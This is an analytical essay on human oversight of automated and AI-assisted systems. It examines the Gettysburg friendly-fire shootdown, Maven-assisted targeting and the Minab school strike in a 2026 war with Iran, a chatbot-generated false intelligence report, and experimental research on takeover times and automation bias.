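Radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is. A jet descending towards a carrier can look much like an approaching missile, as the Tornado did to the Patriot battery in 2003. The track's history might have helped tell them apart, because a missile comes from a launch site, whereas these jets had been flying around the strike group. If the radar picked the jets up late, they would have looked more like newly launched missiles. Uber's software similarly discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

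CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, notes that everyone involved had Link 16 and Mode 5 IFF. None of this was due to missing equipment, but the equipment could not be relied on.

### Why the crew didn't know

Several watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the ship's screens, told investigators that IFF had failed often during the deployment. Crew members had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group had left them essentially unaddressed. The people on duty when the ship fired did not know that IFF was failing at that moment.

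The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch changed in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They could not have learned much from an empty space on the screen, because IFF gets no reply from a missile and a broken IFF may get none from a friendly jet. Link 16 had come back online more than two hours earlier, so the crew had some reason to think it was working. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

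That belief changes what a missing reply means. Suppose the crew initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that an unknown track is a missile, which is odds of 1 to 4. A missile never replies to IFF, so Bayes' rule gives:

odds after no reply = odds before ÷ chance that a friendly jet gives no reply

If IFF misses 2 per cent of friendly jets, the odds become 0.25 ÷ 0.02, or 12.5 to 1. The rates here are illustrative.

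| Friendly jets that IFF misses | Chance that a track with no reply is a missile |
|---|---|
| 2% (working normally) | 93% |
| 50% (failing intermittently) | 33% |
| 100% (not working) | 20% |

A crew that wrongly believes IFF is working would be 93 per cent sure that the track is a missile, when the evidence supports only 20 per cent. If the crew also receives no position report from the track over Link 16, and assumes that this network independently misses 2 per cent of friendly jets, it would be 99.8 per cent sure. If both systems are down, the correct figure is still 20 per cent. Adding identification systems can therefore make a crew more confident in a mistake, unless the crew can tell which systems are working.

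### "Stop shooting at us"

The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. The crew of the first jet saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit the jet.

The strike group's staff got their first sign of trouble at 11.25, when the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which denote friendly aircraft, on what the screens had shown as an enemy missile. At least one display in the strike group was therefore correctly marking the aircraft as friendly by then. A call of "Stop shooting at us" then came over a voice circuit.

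The second jet was about a minute behind the first. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile launch and turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the jet shook as the missile passed behind it and fell into the sea. CAPSS credits the pilot's manoeuvre for the miss, but The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

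The battle watch captain, the officer who should have stopped the firing, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ says people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if some of those calls came from people with no authority to give the order.

The five-minute delay does not explain the second shot, because an order given after two minutes would also have come too late to prevent the launch. The delay mattered more for the third aircraft, which the cruiser could have fired at in that time. The investigators still thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That would have been difficult with only about a minute between the launches. Scharre thought a supervisor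 might still stop a second wrong shot, but this one came before anyone acted on the warnings.

A better opportunity to prevent the incident came before the first launch. Investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to do so. The Washington Times quotes a reference to "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. The most obvious was that the carrier was expecting them.

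### The judgement of the captain

The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said it was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators particularly criticised the lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake.

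Crew members had also relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). This fits the definition of automation bias, but the case is unusual because the Gettysburg's screens labelled the jets only as unknown, and the crew concluded that they were missiles. In 2003, Patriot's computers had themselves reported missiles. After hours of real attacks, the Gettysburg's crew may also have seen what they expected to see, as the Navy thought the Vincennes crew had.

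Aegis can fire without a person's approval, but the investigators treated the shootdown as the captain's decision, and nothing in the published findings suggests that machine learning was involved. The incident is therefore much better evidence about human approval than about weapons that choose their own targets. Requiring a person to authorise each shot gives little protection when that person relies on a tactical picture assembled by faulty software and cannot see the faults.

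The investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the crew's skills. This is persuasive about the preceding weeks, when the failures were frequent, but less so about the last few minutes, when he trusted equipment that nobody had told him was failing. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group.

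The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), is less balanced. It cites too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion, but doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or radar. The Navy's report on the Vincennes has a similar emphasis.

It isn't clear whether the Navy punished Hodges. Air Force Times and TWZ both say that it relieved him of command in January 2025, but in the Navy "relieve" can mean either a dismissal or a routine handover. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses it in the second sense. Hodges had held the post since February 2023, which The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" but refused to say what these were.

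### Repairs to Aegis and retraining

A Navy officer who briefed reporters said the Gettysburg's IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives led by its centre for surface and mine warfare.

More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in these combat operations. If many of them had the same fault and only the Gettysburg shot down an American jet, the fault alone can't explain the shootdown. On 22 December it coincided with a change of watch, a helicopter landing, a broken radar overhead and a plan that the crew didn't understand. Some of the other ships may have been lucky. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the same conflict mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, and missed only because its radar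 malfunctioned.

Repairing IFF was still probably the most useful remedy, since a working system should have identified the jets as friendly despite everything else that went wrong. But to guard against faults not yet known, the crew would also need a display that shows when an identity source has stopped working, and each outgoing watch would have to tell the next which sources are unreliable. Navy officials have described the software corrections and the training only in general terms, without saying whether they include either measure. A senior official told reporters that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen.

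### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that all six crew members ejected safely and that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the crew or the software on the ground failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals, without claiming that either did. CENTCOM's announcement did not identify a cause.

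## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners used software to help choose targets on the ground, including buildings. Because buildings don't move, the time people had to check each one depended mostly on how many targets their commanders wanted to hit, and how soon. The Gettysburg's crew, by contrast, had only minutes to judge objects flying towards the carrier.

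Most public evidence about this work comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon reported on the war mainly in numbers, and its leaders stopped giving press conferences after early May, according to an article in The Atlantic summarised by 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site.

### From intelligence to a list of targets

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The fullest account of the system's use against Iran is a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). According to the investigation, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders use it to choose targets and direct their forces.

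For a fixed site such as a naval base, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence analysts work out what the site is and record it in a database.
2. Staff feed the records of possible targets into Maven.
3. Maven helps them draw up a list of proposed targets, based partly on how well each one serves the aims of the operation.
4. Imagery specialists, lawyers and targeteers (who match weapons to targets) review the proposals.
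5. A commander approves the strike, and a crew launches the weapon.

People are in the loop at the last two steps, and Maven doesn't fire anything. But the reviewers start from a list that already gives each site a label and a reason for attacking it. Compiling such a list used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Their estimate covers the time needed to assemble a list, not the time anyone spent checking that its entries were true.

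The language model's role is much less clear. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and helped to generate and prioritise targets, but he doesn't separate Claude's contribution from the rest. In general, a language model can summarise written reports, answer a planner's questions about them and draft the case for choosing a target. It might detect that an analyst's written remark contradicts a database label if it has access to both, but it can also produce a fluent summary that is wrong.

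Members of Congress have struggled to learn basic facts about AI's role in the war. Iran's Mehr News, in *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, quoted a senator who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting, but that she needed to know for certain. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg contradict her.

### Minutes per target

The Los Angeles Times reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The Pentagon counted 13,000 in the first weeks. If "first weeks" means four, that is about 460 a day, less than half the first day's rate. These figures cover all places hit, whether or not they were the right ones, including the school in Minab.

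The average time available to check a target is simple to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each reviewer works ÷ number of targets

Suppose 1,000 targets are each checked once by one person, and every reviewer works 12 hours a day without a break. The two smallest teams in the table are the sizes of Central Command's civilian-harm team before and after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts. That team's job was to help planners avoid killing civilians.

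| Reviewers | Time per target with one day to review | Time per target with five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (after the cuts) | 43 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 (before the cuts) | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |

The Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers or the time they spent, so the example can't show how long anyone looked at a particular site. Analysts had also identified some of the targets years earlier. Still, a longer list means less time for each target unless the military adds reviewers or extends the deadline. If Maven saves a staff three hours, commanders can give those hours to the reviewers or ask for more targets. Officials involved in the investigation said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets in February.

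Planners hurried because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That reason applies to a missile launcher that is about to fire, but it is much weaker for a building that somebody has doubts about, which the military could usually have left for the second day.

Even a small error rate also produces a substantial number of errors when the list is long. Suppose one entry in 100 is out of date and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those. In a list of 1,000 targets, ten entries would be out of date and reviewers would miss one. In a list of 13,000, they would miss 13.

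Approval by additional reviewers, such as a lawyer and a commander, adds little to the first analyst's judgement if they all rely on the same database entry. Similarly, a second Patriot battery's report added little when the same interference misled both radars.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, next to a site still run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

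Reported death tolls differ. In March, Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, while the US government had not confirmed any number, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In September and October, Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In November, the Tehran Times' *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels* gave 156, including at least 120 children. The latest figure, more than 170, comes from 72news.ru's 22 November summary of The Atlantic.

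#### Official findings

The Pentagon has published no findings. Within a week of the strike, US military investigators had not reached a conclusion but thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters article *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command.

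Officials told Bloomberg that by September that investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October they said that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. As of 22 November the Pentagon had not given a cause for the strike. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain language meant to force the report's release.

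CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes this review as the last phase of the main investigation, which would conflict with what officials told Bloomberg. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* mentions the review and the March investigation separately, so CNN and Bloomberg may both be right.

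A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. According to the Los Angeles Times, it concluded that US forces had not checked the target as thoroughly as they were obliged to, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

#### The account of unnamed officials

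Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that many small failures led to the strike. The main one was outdated intelligence. Analysts had classified the site as a military compound years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry when part of it became a school.

Anyone can check some of this in commercial satellite images. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

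In the spring of 2026 nobody had established whether Maven had any part in selecting the school. The Los Angeles Times now reports that the site was entered into Maven along with other potential targets, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and came out as one of the targets recommended for the first day. It isn't clear how much the software affected the choice. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so planners working by hand from the same database might have chosen the site too.

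The officials also said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission, taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contracts provide. Tesla's drivers had similarly come to expect too much of Autopilot, despite the many warnings in the manual.

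An official who blames overreliance on AI draws attention away from the people who neglected the database, while Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some, so such a warning was evidently possible. Whether it would have caught the Minab entry depends on whether it had access to recent images or the analyst's remarks from 2019.

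The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams also didn't review the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory. Hegseth had cut the teams' staff by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning, so restoring the staff alone might not have led to a review. They couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

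#### What remains unknown

No public account shows how many people approved the Minab strike, how long each spent on it, or whether any of them looked at a recent image. It is also unknown whether Claude processed the entry.

Even the timing of the missiles is uncertain. A photo caption published by Fox News refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions specialist told Reuters that images suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the neighbouring compound. A 40-minute gap might have left time to call off the second missile, but only if someone had realised what the first one hit.

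### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that an intelligence report prepared with AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. CNN cited unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved answered its questions.

The error began with an analyst at US Special Operations Command, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

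Military officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence. Two sources said that an armed boarding party was getting ready and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war", though that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

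CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also unclear why the officials looked again. They may have had a routine check before any boarding, or one person may have become suspicious. A routine check would probably catch the next false report too, but someone might not become suspicious next time.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who passed on a chatbot's conclusion without adequately checking it, but not the officials who received the report, since they apparently didn't know AI had been involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document. The analyst had used AI to write it in the usual format, which removed the signs that might have made them cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher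 and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, points out in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that the analyst had used a general chatbot, not a tool designed for targeting. The episode is therefore poor evidence about Maven's reliability. But officials told CNN that American agencies have no single standard for checking what AI produces, so a false report from a chatbot can end up in the intelligence that targeting staff use.

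### The dispute over human approval

Two days before CNN published its story, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, invited the public to a hearing in Washington (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). Witnesses told the commission that human approval might not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

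Critics had already made this argument about Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, although there was evidence that up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. At that rate, reviewers would have to catch 100 mistakes in a list of 1,000 targets.

The military answers that people make the decisions and that AI improves precision. The first claim is formally true of Maven, since a commander has to approve each strike, but approval doesn't show whether the commander had enough time and information to refuse. A CNN source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fratricide, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

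Summers adds that deciding whether to strike involves more than checking a target's label. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still divide an alliance or turn a local population hostile, and no fixed rule determines whether it is worth that risk. Summers doesn't think Western militaries can keep their present standard of oversight when targeting moves at machine speed, but he wants them to redesign that oversight and use AI to improve it.

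The argument that AI could make targeting more precise has some merit. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually identify legitimate targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties it examined to misidentified targets. The Minab strike also hit a misidentified target, and software could compare old labels with new satellite images for every target on a list.

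Even if each strike is more precise, the military can make more mistakes in total by striking more targets. If planners choose 200 targets by hand and 2 per cent are wrong, they hit four wrong places. If software halves the error rate but lets them attack 1,000 targets, they hit ten. To test the military's claim, outsiders would need error rates for comparable strikes with and without AI, which the Pentagon hasn't published.

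Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relies on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm either account. Oversight inside the Pentagon also looks weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional audit of ten military AI projects in which officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

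### Speed and review at Minab and on the ship

The claim that Maven cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes is reasonably well supported, although it comes from unnamed officials and nobody has published measurements. The evidence is stronger that human approval doesn't amount to verification. The Minab site passed every approval stage the military required, despite a mistake visible in commercial satellite images.

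It is harder to show that reviewers of the Minab target simply had too little time. The database entry had been wrong for years before the rush, and another hour spent on it might not have helped, though a few minutes with a recent photograph of the playground might have revealed the error. Time pressure probably mattered because it discouraged people from checking anything beyond the target list. This inference is consistent with what the officials said but goes further than they did.

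The case of the Chinese ship supports a more hopeful claim, that people can catch an AI error late in the process if they go back to the evidence behind it. But it is a single case, and CNN would not have heard about false reports that nobody caught. It also does not support relying on a commander's approval alone, because officials had launched aircraft before anyone checked the cargo.

Neither case shows whether AI increased or reduced the number of civilians killed in the war. For Minab, the Pentagon could at least clarify how people reviewed the target by publishing when each reviewer opened the file and which images they saw, if Maven keeps such records.

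## What the supervisors could see and how long they had

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how long anyone looked at the Minab target before the strike. For most of the other cases, investigators worked out the timing well enough to compare it with what the supervisor could see. The table sorts the faults into four kinds:

- **Perception:** the machine misread its surroundings, which includes wrong labels and predictions.
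- **Action:** the machine's response did harm.
- **Handover:** control or a decision passed to people who were not ready for it.
- **Information:** the people in charge had data that was wrong, missing or hard to read.

| Case | What the machine got wrong | What the supervisor could see | Time budget | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Kept relabelling Herzberg, mispredicted her path, withheld the brakes | The road; no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver | Perception, action |
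| Tesla, Williston | Did not detect a crossing truck | The road; no alert about the truck | Under 8 seconds | Perception |
| Tesla, Mountain View | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | The road; no alert | About 4 seconds | Perception |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Misjudged the collision and pulled over with a woman underneath | A video link, once the car was already moving | None | Perception, action |
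| Waymo power cut | Sent too many requests for help at once | Requests from individual cars | No fixed limit; delays grew for nearly an hour before Waymo suspended service | Handover |
| Lion Air 610 | Trimmed nose-down repeatedly because of one false sensor | Stall, speed and altitude warnings, none of which mentioned MCAS | At most about 6 minutes of repeated trimming | Perception, action, information |
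| Air France 447 | Lost valid speeds for up to a minute and disconnected | A correct but interrupted stall warning; bars indicating a climb | About 2 minutes | Handover, information |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Classified a jet as a missile | A missile symbol; no IFF reply | About 1 minute | Perception |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Displayed a missile that probably didn't exist | Matching reports from two batteries | Seconds | Perception, action |
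| Vincennes | Nothing in the flight data | Correct altitude, but no climb indicator | About 4 minutes | Information |
| Gettysburg | Did not mark returning jets as friendly | "Unknown" tracks; no clear sign that IFF was failing | Unpublished for the first shot; about 1 minute for the second | Information |
| Minab school | Reportedly proposed a target from an outdated record | A site labelled as military | Unpublished | Information |
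| Chinese ship | Misidentified the cargo | An intelligence report in the usual format | Unpublished | Perception, information |

The drivers had only seconds, but they could check the machine by looking through the windscreen. The pilots and military crews mostly had a minute or more, but nearly everything they knew came from the machine's own sensors, labels and displays, and the extra time did not make up for that. Almost every row in the table describes a failure, so it can't show how often people with minutes to respond succeed, as the Lion Air crew did on the flight before the crash.

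### The time budget as an inequality

A supervisor can prevent the harm only if these times fit together:

notice + understand + decide + act + take effect ≤ time from first usable warning to harm

The last term on the left is the time the action takes, such as a car's braking time. Subtracting it from the right-hand side gives the time budget. A warning is usable if a person could work out from it what to do.

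For the Tempe crash, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds before needing to brake. Stopping would have taken another 2.1 seconds, so the total time available was 4.1 to 6.1 seconds. Nineteen minutes before the crash, Vasquez had taken 3 seconds to take control after a signal from the car. At that pace, she would have needed 5.1 seconds to take control and stop, which fits the longer estimate but not the shorter one. She actually looked up about one second before the crash, which was less time than braking alone required.

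Herzberg was in plain view, so Vasquez had independent evidence, meaning evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason the machine was. But Vasquez had looked away for as long as 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, so a few more seconds to react would have helped only if something had made her look up.

The Air France crew had far longer. BEA thought recovery was unlikely from about two minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The senior copilot noticed the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, but the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The pitch and engine thrust displays, which don't rely on the speed probes, gave them independent evidence. But the flight director bars indicated a climb, the stall warning came and went, and the crew couldn't tell which indications to believe. The 13 other crews that BEA studied kept control, including four that never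 identified the problem. Holding the aircraft steady was safe whatever had failed, so those crews could act without finishing the "understand" step.

On the Gettysburg, extra time could even have made the crew more confident in the mistake. In the earlier illustration, one unanswered IFF query made the crew 93 per cent sure that a track was a missile, when the correct figure was 20 per cent because IFF was not working. If the crew spends a few more seconds on a second query and treats the silence as fresh evidence, its estimate rises to 99.8 per cent.

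Asking the carrier which aircraft it was expecting would have been a better use of the time. Suppose the carrier's staff could account for nine in ten of their returning jets. The call would clear those jets, and if the staff could not account for the track, the chance that it was a missile would rise to 71 per cent. The Patriot officers who held their fire on 2 April 2003 had the extra time and the flight data that the Gettysburg's crew needed.

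### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the experimental evidence on response times comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. It measured takeover time from the takeover request or the hazard to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It compared conditions within each study, looked for patterns across studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model.

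All three methods gave the same overall results. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers' average response times vary widely between studies. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), puts the average across studies at 2.72 seconds.

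People also use some of any extra time they get. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, average takeover times were 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. With 4 more seconds available, the average response was 1.9 seconds slower, which left only about half of the extra time as a margin. These figures come from different experiments, and other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap in takeover times.

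An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that mean takeover times were about 12 per cent longer than the median, because a few slow responses pull the mean up. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with this skew, a mean of 2.72 seconds implies that about 65 per cent of drivers need more than 2 seconds and about 15 per cent need more than 4, the two ends of the NTSB's range for Tempe. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two reviews, but real responses do have a long tail. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeovers in non-critical situations that lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

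Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, and times in real cars can differ substantially. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) add that participants knew they were in an experiment and that the figures measure how fast drivers responded, not how well. This last limit matters most for combat, because braking is usually sensible even when the driver doesn't understand the hazard, while an air-defence operator who presses a button within three seconds may have shot down an ally.

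### How long people stay alert

Takeover studies usually begin with a signal, but a supervisor may have to notice trouble without one. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime concern that radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move in equal steps around a blank dial for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that.

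Reliable automation makes this harder. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. The participants caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This effect disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, which suggests that Uber took a risk when it gave one operator both the watching and the logging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review with a similar result for decision aids. People made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

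These findings apply well to Tempe and to the long, quiet watches of a Patriot crew, but less well to the Gettysburg, whose crew had been under attack for hours and was unlikely to be bored. Mackworth's volunteers also knew exactly what they were looking for, so his experiment can't show whether an alert person would recognise a friendly jet that the screen has labelled unknown.

### Following wrong advice

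*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied trust in AI advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, with some of its features hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong. They were told it came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could keep their answer or change it.

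People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from AI. The figure was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they recognise its limits as they learn more.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on AI rather than how often AI misled them. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, and the simpler statistical models explained 2 per cent or less of the variation in who changed an answer. Horowitz and Kahn also assumed that the public would do this task much as soldiers would.

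Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested that assumption in 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9 per cent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the statistical model's predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

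The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human or AI, which made little difference. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in training. This is sensible as long as the claim about testing is true. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust a system that their own army vouched for.

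West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish that, because the academy selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely known. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so nobody had to notice that a system had failed to raise an alert, as the Gettysburg's crew had to. The cadets took part for a tiny amount of course credit and didn't have to weigh their own risk of death against the risk of killing a colleague.

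Neither experiment shows what happens when people have less time to consider the advice. Shaw and Nave, two Wharton researchers, came closer to testing this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people logic puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer, along with a chatbot they could choose to consult. They had secretly set the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Overall, people with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale.

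In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had unlimited time. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time with the time limit and 74.6 per cent without it, so the limit didn't make them more likely to follow bad advice.

Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in The Stanford Daily, claims that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure comes from a separate analysis that pooled all three experiments and compared following a wrong answer with overriding it and then solving the puzzle. The odds ratio was 3.19, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be very small. The clearest change was among people who resisted. Under the time limit, only 6.2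 per cent of cases ended in a correct override, about 12 percentage points fewer, while failed overrides rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent. Hurried people still doubted the chatbot, but they had less time to find the right answer themselves.

That result fits the Patriot crews better than simple deference does, because a crew that distrusts a track still has to work out what the object is. But the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, while a radar screen often doesn't show enough to identify an object. Participants also lost nothing by answering wrongly, except a small payment in the third experiment.

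### Rejecting correct advice

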